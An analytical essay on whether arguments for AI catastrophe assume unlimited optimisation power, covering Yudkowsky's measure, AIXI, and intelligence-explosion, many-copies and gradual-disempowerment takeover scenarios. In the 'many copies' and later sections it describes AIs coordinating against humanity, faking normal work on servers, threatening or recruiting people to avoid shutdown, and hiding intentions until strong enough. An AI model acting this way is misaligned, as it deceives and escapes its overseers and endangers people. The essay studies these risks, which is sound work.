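# Do arguments for AI catastrophe assume that optimisation power grows without limit?

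## What optimisation power means and what "without bound" could mean

Optimisation power is how strongly a process pushes outcomes towards those it ranks highly. The idea is central to the debate over whether advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Arguments that it could (risk arguments, for short) often rest on the claim that more capable systems will be better at steering the world towards their goals, whatever the field. Critics object that this treats ability as if it could grow without limit, when real ability has ceilings, varies from task to task, and is held up by the need for things like experiments, computing power and permission. Defenders mostly answer that their arguments only require an AI to be sufficiently better than people, not unlimited in ability.

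How much of this is real disagreement depends on what "more powerful" means, and the phrase does have at least one reasonably exact definition.

### Optimisation processes

An optimisation process is anything that reliably brings about outcomes from a small, favoured part of all those possible. Examples include a person building a car, a chess program, and evolution. Evolution has no mind, but natural selection keeps the chance mutations that help organisms reproduce, and over a few billion years this has produced animals such as rabbits. A process can therefore "rank" outcomes without wanting anything, as long as it tends towards some outcomes over others from many different starting points.

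The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early author of risk arguments, explained the idea in a 2008 blog post, *Optimization*. He considers it useful in practice to call something an optimiser when its goal is a better guide to what will happen than its inner workings are. Anyone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, would find it far easier to predict that Deep Blue would win than to predict its moves. To predict where a billiard ball will stop, by contrast, you normally have to follow every bounce.

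The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the comments on *Optimization* that, with enough freedom in choosing the preferences, almost any behaviour counts as optimising something. Even a stone could be said to optimise for staying where it is. Yudkowsky replied that a supposed preference has to predict outcomes in advance. He speaks of "processes" and not just "optimisers" because, as the same thread explains, a nuclear power station takes several crews of people, an economy and a history of science. If so, an AI may have to outdo that whole system rather than one clever person.

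### Yudkowsky's measure

A second post, Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), puts a number on all this. The recipe needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, meaning the probability that each outcome would have if nothing were optimising. Take the outcome that came about, add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good, and take minus the logarithm, base 2, of the total:

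optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (baseline probability of an outcome at least this good)

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process produces the fourth best. Four outcomes are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well at random is 4/1,024, or 1/256. Since 256 is 2⁸, the process has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The second-best outcome would have been 9 bits and the best 10. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance of being matched at random would be about 20 bits.

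Ten bits is the maximum in this example, because nothing can rank above the best outcome. With N equally likely outcomes, the measure cannot exceed log₂ N. Taken literally, then, unlimited optimisation power is impossible in any finite space of outcomes. This gives critics only a weak objection, because the ceiling depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. Dividing each outcome into a million equally likely variants, with a strict order among them, raises the ceiling by about 20 bits without changing anything in the world. On a continuous scale there may be no ceiling. If the aim is to place a mark as near as possible to the middle of a line, each halving of the error adds another bit, without limit, though the improvements soon become too small for anyone to care about.

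Bits also do not convert into money, force or harm. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world survives. If the odds are even beforehand, forcing the switch into the right position takes one bit. The number of bits does not depend on the stakes, because the measure uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another.

This matters for arguments about diminishing returns, where each further unit of effort or intelligence brings a smaller gain than the last. Suppose the 1,024 outcomes are business plans, and the better half each earn between £99 and £100 while the worse half earn nothing. The first bit secures at least £99, and the other nine together add at most £1. With another set of plans, nearly all the money might come from the tenth bit. How much extra optimisation helps depends on the problem as much as on the optimiser, and no general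 theory of intelligence will settle it for every problem.

The baseline is also a problem. *Optimization* gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which has some 10²⁹ atoms. Only an infinitesimal fraction of their possible arrangements would make a car of any kind. Measured against random arrangements of matter, ordinary human engineering already scores an enormous number of bits, as would an AI, so the interesting quantity is the difference between their scores. Yudkowsky similarly notes that when people judge machines, a solution that looks obvious to them seems to need no optimisation, though a chimpanzee might never find it. For most real problems nobody can calculate the exact figure, and the post offers the measure as an ideal to approximate.

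### Resources and easy problems

Tim Tyler, another commenter on *Optimization*, objected that the measure leaves out resources. If time and computing don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. An algorithm that checks all 1,024 outcomes and picks the best one gets the maximum 10 bits without any cleverness.

The post *Optimization* separates power from intelligence, so that a person who loses a limb becomes less powerful but no less intelligent. It suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. In the running example, drawing outcomes at random (with repeats allowed) takes 256 tries on average to hit one of the top four. That is 8 bits for 256 tries, or 1/32 of a bit per try. A method that halves the remaining outcomes with each test gets there in eight tests, at one bit each. Both methods have the same power, but the second is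 32 times as efficient. On this view evolution is powerful but unintelligent, since it needs millions of species and vast amounts of time to do what engineers increasingly do in years.

Time, memory, energy and raw materials have no common unit, so dividing optimisation power by resources requires someone to choose how to weight them. There is also a respectable case against dividing at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, call resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, they will affect performance whether or not the definition mentions them. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller.

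The risk arguments depend on total optimisation power, not power per unit of resources. An AI that destroyed humanity wastefully would still have destroyed it. Efficiency matters indirectly, because getting more out of each computer gives more total power from the same hardware. *Optimization* calls a "powerful optimization process" necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, but it does not describe that process as unlimited.

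Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made a different and I think more damaging objection.

The measure doesn't account for how easy the search is. A tiny target in a huge space is easy to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has no helpful structure. In the comments on *Optimization*, Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point nearest to zero. If the point has 100 coordinates, each with 1,024 possible values from zero upwards, the right answer (all zeros) is worth 1,000 bits, even though a one-line program can find it.

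Yudkowsky answered that how hard a problem feels is different from how much optimisation goes into solving it. Deep Blue's programmers did a fixed amount of work and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, but the machine still exerted power in every game. He thought the right comparison was of Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat, not of Kasparov with the programmers. Legg still disagreed, because he thought simple programs on modest hardware should not get massive scores on a measure of "the power of a mind".

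Legg has the stronger argument about comparing scores across problems. There is no useful way to rank a thousand bits on Goetz's problem against ten bits on a hard one. Yudkowsky's measure still describes what a process achieved on one problem, relative to one baseline. But to assess the risk, we need to know whether people or an AI would prevail if they wanted different futures, and we can't work that out from scores on separate problems, however many bits they add up to.

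### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed a measure that covers many problems at once. *Universal Intelligence* starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a numerical reward. Nearly any task can be described this way. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and gets a reward when it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are strongly biased, a good learner should notice and change its guess.

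The score adds up the agent's results over every environment that a computer program could describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1 by stipulation. K is the environment's complexity, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but scores very low because it can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward and usually repeats the best one.

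The agent with the highest possible score is called AIXI. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones more credence, and updates those credences as observations come in. At each step it works out the possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, because no program can calculate K in general. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, add that a specialist can get more reward than AIXI at the specialist's own task, but no agent can beat AIXI's weighted average across all environments. Programs can approximate AIXI from below, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains.

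In the best-known formal theory of machine intelligence, no score can exceed 1, because the weights add up to at most 1 and no reward total exceeds 1. Both caps are there to keep the sum finite, so we can infer little about the world from them. Nor can we tell from the theory how people compare. Legg and Hutter remark that much of the human brain specialises in handling human senses, and that without experiments it is hard to know how well a person would score. Which of two agents scores higher can also depend on the choice of reference machine, the computer whose programs fix the value of K. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may not be the figure that matters in this one.

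In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "optimisation power" differently from Yudkowsky, to mean the design effort that goes into improving a system. It is one term in an equation for how fast the system's intelligence grows. A system could receive a great deal of optimisation power in Bostrom's sense while exerting very little in Yudkowsky's.

### Three readings of the claim

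A quantity can keep growing forever and still stay below a fixed limit. The sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises at every step but never reaches 1. So the claim that smarter systems will always steer outcomes a little better does not imply that optimisation power grows without bound.

On the no-limit reading, optimisation power can grow without a ceiling. Hardly anyone defends this as a claim about physical machines, but it turns up in mathematical models. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent's optimising power as a number k that runs from zero to infinity. The paper is about proxy failure, where people lose what they really want because a system pushes hard on an imperfect measure of it. One version of the model multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(k × value), where value is how much the agent itself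 values that outcome, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches, which gives four possible outcomes. One is a crash, which the agent values at 1.0 because its training went wrong. It values the others at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. If all four start out equally likely, the formula puts the chance of a crash at 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and above 99% when k is 50. k can grow without limit, but its effect is bounded because the chance of a crash can't exceed 100%. On Yudkowsky's measure, the crash counts as two bits of optimisation because it is the agent's first choice out of four.

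Taking k to infinity is a convenience here, because with a finite set of outcomes some finite k comes as close to the limit as anyone likes. In the junction example, the damage is nearly complete by k = 50. The limit doesn't show how large k has to be in a realistic case, or whether any real system would get there, which is what the critics want to know. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) states a related result in terms of a threshold. It finds that a "sufficiently capable" agent with a flawed goal brings about catastrophe unless the description of that goal contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. Tight enough limits on capability, however, can leave people better off than they are now. Assuming that capability passes a threshold, even a very high one, is different from assuming that it has no limit.

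On the high-ceiling reading, optimisation power has a limit, but it is far above human ability. Genewein and colleagues hold something close to this view. They describe superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people across nearly all cognitive tasks, as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and list constraints such as the speed of light and the time experiments take. They also think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for large collections of AI systems, because computers can run faster, hold more in memory and copy themselves exactly. Their bar for superintelligence is finite and set relative to people. Such a system would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would do so perhaps ten times faster.

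On the sufficient-advantage reading, an AI needs only enough superiority over people to defeat or displace them. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, defends this view against critics who cite the steep growth in computing that hard problems require. It argues in part that a small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionate returns. Chess shows how this could happen even under a hard ceiling. No result is better than a win, yet under the standard rating formula a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the available points. But in chess both sides have the same pieces and outside help is forbidden, so it is unclear how far real conflicts resemble it.

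Different evidence would count against each reading. A proof from physics that computation has limits would refute the no-limit reading but not the other two. Refuting the high-ceiling reading requires showing that the limit is near human ability. Even that might not refute the sufficient-advantage reading, because an advantage can come from quantity. The essay *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that the human brain is already close to physically efficient. A commenter accepted this but replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. This reply assumes that the superintelligence would be allowed to build it, but not that thinking can improve forever.

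### How high, how fast and how broad

Arguments about "unlimited" AI often involve three separate questions: how high ability can go, how fast it rises, and how many domains it covers. Genewein and colleagues separate the first two, asking how smart machines can get in principle and then how quickly they will get smarter. Ability could rise sharply within months and stop at a modest level, or it could rise slowly for a century towards a ceiling far above human ability. In the second case, people would have much longer to respond.

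Talk of a "singularity" confuses the two. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, and in the equation the quantity becomes infinite at a definite date. Some forecasts of AI that helps to build better AI have this shape. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, friction typically slows such growth long before that date, and the curve bends into an S. But the curve can still rise a long way before it flattens.

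Breadth is another separate property. Deep Blue was far better than nearly everyone at chess, but only at chess. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at a much more useful task but cannot do unrelated ones, such as planning a holiday. Genewein and colleagues exclude such systems from superintelligence. They expect that progress may well be uneven, or "jagged", with machines far above people at some tasks and below them at others. A single average like the Legg-Hutter score hides this unevenness, since two agents with equal scores may be good at quite different things. It is also not obvious that a dangerous system would have to be good at everything, since it might be able to hire people for tasks it could not do itself.

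## How much optimisation power each risk argument needs

Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, 2025) that predictions of AI catastrophe assume unlimited physical power. Georgia Tech, his university, announced the research under the headline "All-Powerful AI Isn't an Existential Threat".

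Heylighen (2026) raises a similar objection about knowledge in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Heylighen argues that more computing helps a great deal with chess, coding or proving theorems, but most decisions concern people, markets and other systems that nobody has enough reliable information to predict. Computation alone is therefore unlikely to give an AI the "near-omniscient power assumed in existential-risk scenarios". In one example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips sets out to remove every possible obstacle. It replaces wood with metal because of termites, then replaces the metal with concrete because metal may rust, but concrete may rot. Hurricanes, sunspots, burrowing rodents and every living person are also obstacles, and the list never ends.

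This is a good argument against an AI that has to foresee everything. But armies and companies face rust and rodents too, and they can defeat their rivals without foreseeing everything that might go wrong. To overpower humanity, an AI would only have to handle the obstacles that people put in its way well enough to win. It may be unable to do even that, but the impossibility of omniscience doesn't show that it is. Georgia Tech's headline has the same weakness, since an AI that is not all-powerful might still be powerful enough to overpower humanity.

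### The basic case

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, wrote down the standard risk argument in order to look for holes in it. As Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, states it, the argument has three premises:

1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given system is likely to be goal-directed.
2. If so, the outcomes that these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
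3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it.

Grace uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The third premise could come true quickly if AI destroys humanity, either because it reaches exceptional intelligence or because highly destructive ideas are available to minds "only mildly beyond our own". It could also come true slowly, since AI might gradually accumulate power and resources by being better than people at getting them. Of these three routes, only the one through exceptional intelligence requires the upper limit on intelligence to be very high.

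*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reduces the argument for AI catastrophe to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then lists four ways people might survive. In a "technical plateau", AI stops improving before it becomes extremely powerful because the science proves too hard. In a "cultural plateau", people ban the research. If neither happens, AI's goals might keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them (oversight).

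Cappelen and colleagues call an AI system "extremely powerful" if it has the kind of capabilities it would need to threaten human survival, and they have in mind a period of a few thousand years. So a technical plateau saves humanity only if AI stops improving before it could destroy humanity on its own and before terrorists could use it to do so. In a later reply to critics, they add that it would not count as a plateau if fairly weak AIs caused human extinction over hundreds of years.

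The definition of "extremely powerful" doesn't mention infinity, so Mueller's charge doesn't apply to it. But it also doesn't specify which abilities would be enough, so measuring an AI's abilities can't show how close it is to meeting the definition. The wording of *AI Survival Stories* is also inconsistent. In the stories without a plateau, AI becomes "arbitrarily capable", and the main objection to oversight is that "arbitrarily powerful AI systems require arbitrarily reliable safety mechanisms". This does sound like an assumption of unlimited power, because if AI power has a limit, so does the reliability that safety mechanisms need. Critics like Mueller therefore have some basis in the text for attributing the assumption to the argument, although the argument doesn't need it.

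How high the danger point lies depends on how the catastrophe is supposed to happen, and there are at least four accounts of that.

### An intelligence explosion

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added a detailed account of what a system might do with such a lead. The argument runs roughly as follows:

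1. People will build an AI that is better than they are at designing AI.
2. This AI will design a better one, which will design a better one again, and so on.
3. The improvements will add up to an AI far more capable than all of humanity.
4. An AI that capable could take control of the future before anyone stopped it.
5. Its goals will conflict with human survival.

Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2, since endless improvement can stay below a fixed limit. If the first AI designer scores 100 on an ability scale, and its successors gain 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, none reaches 120. If the first gain is 1,000 points and later gains halve in the same way, the limit is 2,100, which looks more like what Good had in mind.

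The intelligence-explosion argument works only if the ceiling on optimisation power is far above human ability and self-improvement doesn't stop well below that ceiling. Heylighen expects self-improvement to stop well below it, because an AI that works only on itself learns nothing new about the outside world.

Of the main risk arguments, this one comes closest to what Mueller has in mind. Bostrom's system has "cognitive superpowers" that let it break into software across the world, manipulate people, make plans that nobody would think of, and invent weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to beat any army. These powers are finite, but an AI with all of them would be more or less all-powerful to the people opposing it, and it is fair to ask how likely any AI is to get them all.

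### A sufficient advantage

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They think that machines could get near the limits of physics, far beyond human brains, so they accept the high-ceiling reading. They just don't think that the danger depends on it. In an online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they say that an AI "only strongly superior to humans on one or two dimensions" might already have a decisive advantage, as the Spanish conquistadors did with relatively small ones. Spelled out:

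1. AI will become much better than people in at least one or two respects that decide who wins a conflict.
2. People will not be able to make up for this with their other advantages, such as numbers, money and physical control of the computers.
3. The AI's goals will conflict with human survival.
4. So the AI will defeat humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares relax the number of abilities in which the AI must excel more than the degree, since they still say "strongly superior". Speed is one ability in which a machine could be that far ahead. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person, which comes to about 27 years of thinking per day. The supplement presents this as an illustration of what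 physics allows, not as a forecast. Such a machine would have a large advantage even if it never had a thought that a person couldn't have, though it would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and elections.

The word "sufficient" makes part of the argument true by definition, since an AI with enough of an advantage to defeat humanity could do so. The claim that AI will gain such an advantage still needs support, and whether it is true depends on how large an advantage is enough.

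Grace gives two reasons to think the amount needed could be large. The first is that an AI would be up against a society rather than one person. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann on it, so an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann probably wouldn't outdo a hundred thousand people at weapons research. The second is that people keep getting better tools. An AI agent that made art would be much faster than a person of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a person of late 2022 with an image generator.

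But Grace also describes a case where a small lead over the best human would put an AI ahead of all humanity. Suppose several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and nobody can solve a 10. Society can't solve a 10 either, because adding more people who are stuck at 9 doesn't help. The first AI to solve a 10 would be only slightly better than the best human, but it could do something that all of humanity couldn't. If weapons design or computer hacking is like this, the sufficient advantage may be small. If such work is more like the Manhattan Project, which combined the efforts of many people, one slightly superhuman system won't be enough.

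So this argument needs only the sufficient-advantage reading, and it fails if AI levels off below a sufficient level. It could also fail even if AI never levels off, if people have equally good AI that does what they want.

### Many copies

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at the AI company Anthropic, avoids the question of how clever a single system can get. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, first recaps Bostrom's superpowers and then argues that the danger doesn't rely on them:

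1. People will build an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work that a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. Whoever builds it will be able to run a huge number of copies, which can earn money and find efficiencies to run still more.
3. The copies will work together against humanity.
4. A population with human skills, and with numbers and resources to rival humanity's, could defeat humanity.

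Karnofsky bases these numbers on estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations and running it takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running roughly 300 million copies for a year each. The developer would suddenly have a workforce equal to about 6% of the world's roughly five billion working-age people, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces.

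Only the ratio of the computing used for training to the computing needed to run the system matters here. If running the system took a hundred times as much computing, there would be about three million copies. That is still far more than the number of people any AI company employs, but much less like a rival civilisation. The argument would then depend heavily on the copies' ability to earn money and buy hardware.

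Cappelen and colleagues call this route "supernumerosity". The argument would still hold if every individual system were capped at exactly human level. It still requires a great deal of optimisation power, because the whole population of copies must together be a match for humanity. This is the sufficient-advantage reading applied to a group. The argument fails if AI never becomes able to do whole jobs unaided, or if chips, electricity or the law keep the number of copies down.

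The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which Karnofsky openly assumes. He asks readers to imagine that "for some weird reason" people keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and leaves the reasons for later. He also argues that rival companies and governments would not balance each other out if the AIs on all sides had different goals from people and were willing to cooperate, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans. That is correct if those conditions hold, but AIs that work for competing owners and mostly do as they are told are not a united force, even if there are 300 million of them.

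People could also shut the copies down by unplugging the servers they run on. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but thinks they could get around it. They could use threats, or promises of good treatment later, to recruit people to rent property and servers for them, or they could keep using a company's own servers while faking the signs of normal work. In the version that Cappelen and colleagues give, the problem hardly arises, because people have already put millions of human-level AIs in control of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems. This version is also a better answer to Mueller, since the AIs get their physical power from the people who install them and don't have to work out how to get it.

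### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, drop the assumption that AIs conspire. They don't need a sudden jump in ability, or any AI that disobeys its instructions. They make six claims, which reduce to something like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work.
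2. AI will become a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including running companies and governments.
3. As institutions come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less power to make them.
4. The economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one will tend to spread to the others.
5. People will end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

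Workers receive about 60% of US national income, a share that has been stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay attention to what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. Governments depend on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits might ignore its citizens, as oil-rich states often do, because it would need them less. Redistribution would give people income but worsen the political problem, since people who live on state payments have little influence over the state.

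The process would not need AI to be much better than people. Being as good and cheaper would probably be enough, because firms that kept strict human control would lose business to firms that didn't. Of the four arguments, this one requires the lowest level of ability, but across the widest range of tasks. An AI might gain a sufficient advantage by being better at one or two things, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires AI to replace people in "almost all societal functions". If AI remained uneven, and people were still indispensable for a fifth of all valuable work, they would still earn wages and could go on strike. So the argument fails if AI stays even slightly worse than people at enough important jobs.

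Some risk arguments require even less optimisation power, so a limit would have to be very low to rule out all of them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" catastrophe in which smaller harms from AI weaken economic and political systems until a triggering event causes collapse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) holds that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being superintelligent, general or even human-level.

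Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to the gradual scenarios, that nobody in them fights back and all the feedback loops make matters worse. Jedlička argues that in the history of technology, people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and sometimes change its course, and that the expectation of powerful AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

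This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop it. They answer that companies that profit from automation will spend some of the profits on influencing governments and public opinion. They also propose remedies, such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but expect most limits on AI to be stopgaps because countries that adopt them will fall behind countries that don't. This shows how resistance might fail, but not that the pressure to replace people is stronger than the resistance would be, and Jedlička is right that the conclusion depends on this. A higher or lower ceiling on intelligence makes little difference to the conclusion, because replacement depends mainly on whether people permit it, and they might refuse a brilliant AI or accept a mediocre one.

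### Weaker premises and weaker conclusions

Proponents can therefore drop the claim that optimisation power is unlimited without weakening their argument, and they can drop the claim that its ceiling is very high if they also drop the intelligence explosion. Critics can fairly reply that a weaker premise supports a weaker conclusion. Grace argues that if AI agents are only a little more capable than people with good tools, AI will gain power more slowly and be easier to stop, for example by subsidising human involvement or putting AI at a disadvantage in the economy. Proponents who claim only a modest advantage when asked about ceilings can't return to the original conclusion without further argument.

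For Yudkowsky and Soares, the original conclusion is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, everyone will almost certainly die. The structure that Cappelen and colleagues use makes it possible to see what this takes. They treat the four survival stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban) × P(alignment fails) × P(oversight fails)

Each probability assumes that the earlier layers have already failed. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of doom is 1/16, or about 6%. For a 95% chance of doom, four equally reliable layers would each have to fail about 98.7% of the time. Cappelen and colleagues use this reasoning against optimists, who would need great confidence in their survival stories to rule out any significant risk. It works equally well against extreme pessimists. Suppose someone gives the two plateaus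 and alignment no chance. If oversight would still work 30% of the time because AI is only modestly ahead of people, the chance of doom is 70%, which is terrible but not near-certainty.

There may also be more layers. Replying to the philosopher Leonard Dung, Cappelen and colleagues accept a fifth survival story, in which many superhuman AIs exist and the friendly ones hold back the others. They also accept in principle that, because their method leaves out some ways to survive, it gives an upper bound on the risk, though they doubt that this bound is far too high.

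Even with a modest advantage, catastrophe could still be nearly certain over a long enough period. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant 5% per decade, the chance of at least one in 500 years is about 92%. But this assumes that the risk stays the same for 500 years and that people learn nothing useful about controlling AI in that time. The case for a modest advantage gives no reason to think that is likely.

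Many people who worry about AI never claimed that catastrophe is nearly certain. In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, Häggström sees a substantial risk of an AI apocalypse within a decade or so, but distinguishes this from predicting one. He lists a severe technical obstacle as one way humanity could survive. Retreating to the claim that AI will have only a modest advantage weakens this position very little.

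Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that people get only one real chance to make superhuman AI safe, because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. This would probably be true after an intelligence explosion. If AI had only a modest advantage over people, some of its attempts to seize power should fail, and people could learn from those. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents might even lead to a ban on further research, if they were big enough, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to attribute to a defect that engineers could fix. Bigger accidents would be more likely to lead to a ban, but they are less likely to happen.

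Karnofsky is less hopeful about warnings. Most revolutionaries behave normally before a revolution because isolated attacks on the government are doomed. AIs that wanted to overthrow humanity could similarly wait until they were numerous enough to win, with only scattered incidents beforehand, and the world would go on using them. If so, under almost any limit on AIs' optimisation power, people could have only one chance to prevent a takeover, since the surprise comes from concealment and not from vast intelligence. But waiting may not suit the AIs. Cappelen and colleagues note that AIs may face hostile conditions, with people constantly replacing them with better models. An AI that expected this would have a reason to act early, even at poor odds, which would give people warnings.

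If humans lose control gradually, there is no single decisive moment. People would have many chances to change course, but each would probably be harder to take than the last, because they would have to give up AI they had come to depend on.

The claim that people would be helpless is harder to support if AIs have only a modest advantage. Countries often have conflicting goals but seldom wipe each other out, partly because each can do the other serious damage. When a critic raised this, Cappelen and colleagues answered that deterrence requires the two sides to have comparable power, and that people might be unable to deter AIs "vastly more powerful than humans". Someone who assumes a modest advantage can't give this answer, because deterrence between comparable sides should work roughly as it does between countries. People would also start with most of the money, the legal rights and the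 allies, and, as Grace points out, they might refuse to give important jobs to systems they don't trust.

Friendly AIs could also help humanity survive. Suppose each superhuman AI has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of survival. If there are thousands and they bargain, the aligned ones should end up with about 30% of the resources, and humanity survives on that share. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a naive model and list several ways it could fail. The AIs might fight instead of bargaining, alignment might make the friendly ones weaker, or the hostile ones might easily destroy humanity even while friendly ones exist.

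That last possibility is the strongest reason to think defenders could be helpless even if optimisation power has a low ceiling. If attacking is much easier than defending, a small advantage may be enough, which is why Grace's outline includes destructive ideas that slightly superhuman minds could find. An AI that designed a sufficiently lethal virus could succeed without outthinking the world's doctors at everything, as long as it stayed ahead of them until it was too late. The AIs Karnofsky describes could also win gradually, by building up enough destructive power in one place to make people hesitate to attack them, as many small countries have done, and growing from there.

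## Limits from physics, computational complexity and chaos

Some limits apply to every intelligence, whether it runs on neurons or on chips. They protect people only if they constrain an AI soon after it surpasses human ability, because an AI that reached them much later might already have defeated humanity.

### Six kinds of limit

Genewein and colleagues, who expect machines to go well beyond people, list six kinds of limit on a superintelligence:

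| Kind of limit | What it means |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Nothing travels faster than light, erasing information costs energy, and a finite space with finite energy holds finite information |
| Real time | Experiments on weather, living things or economies take as long as they take, unless a good enough simulation can replace them |
| Physical manipulation | Some arrangements of matter are impossible, and building the others takes time, energy and materials |
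| Ignorance | Knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise, which restricts prediction and control |
| Computational complexity | Some problems need impossibly large amounts of computing |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever stop |

People face all of these limits too. Genewein and colleagues also warn that the limits make it hard to say whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a whole human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. To argue that a limit would keep AI from far surpassing people, a critic has to show that people are already close to that limit.

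### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on neural networks and graphics chips, thinks that the human brain is close to one of the physical limits on computation. Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* relies on Landauer's principle that erasing a bit of information always releases some heat, at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Cannell estimates that the brain runs on 10 watts and that its synapses, the connections between neurons, perform perhaps 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, over 30 million times Landauer's minimum, so the brain looks very wasteful at first sight. In a passage that Cannell quotes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Yudkowsky estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit allows.

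Cannell replies that a synapse does much more than erase a bit. He treats each operation as an analogue multiplication, and assumes that the more precise synapses are accurate to about 8 bits. That precision takes around 100,000 charged particles, because with fewer, random noise would swamp the result. On this basis, the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt, and its wiring needs about the same. The brain would then be within roughly a factor of ten of the least energy that a conventional computer of its size could use for the same work. If so, better chips could not give an AI that has just matched the brain another millionfold gain.

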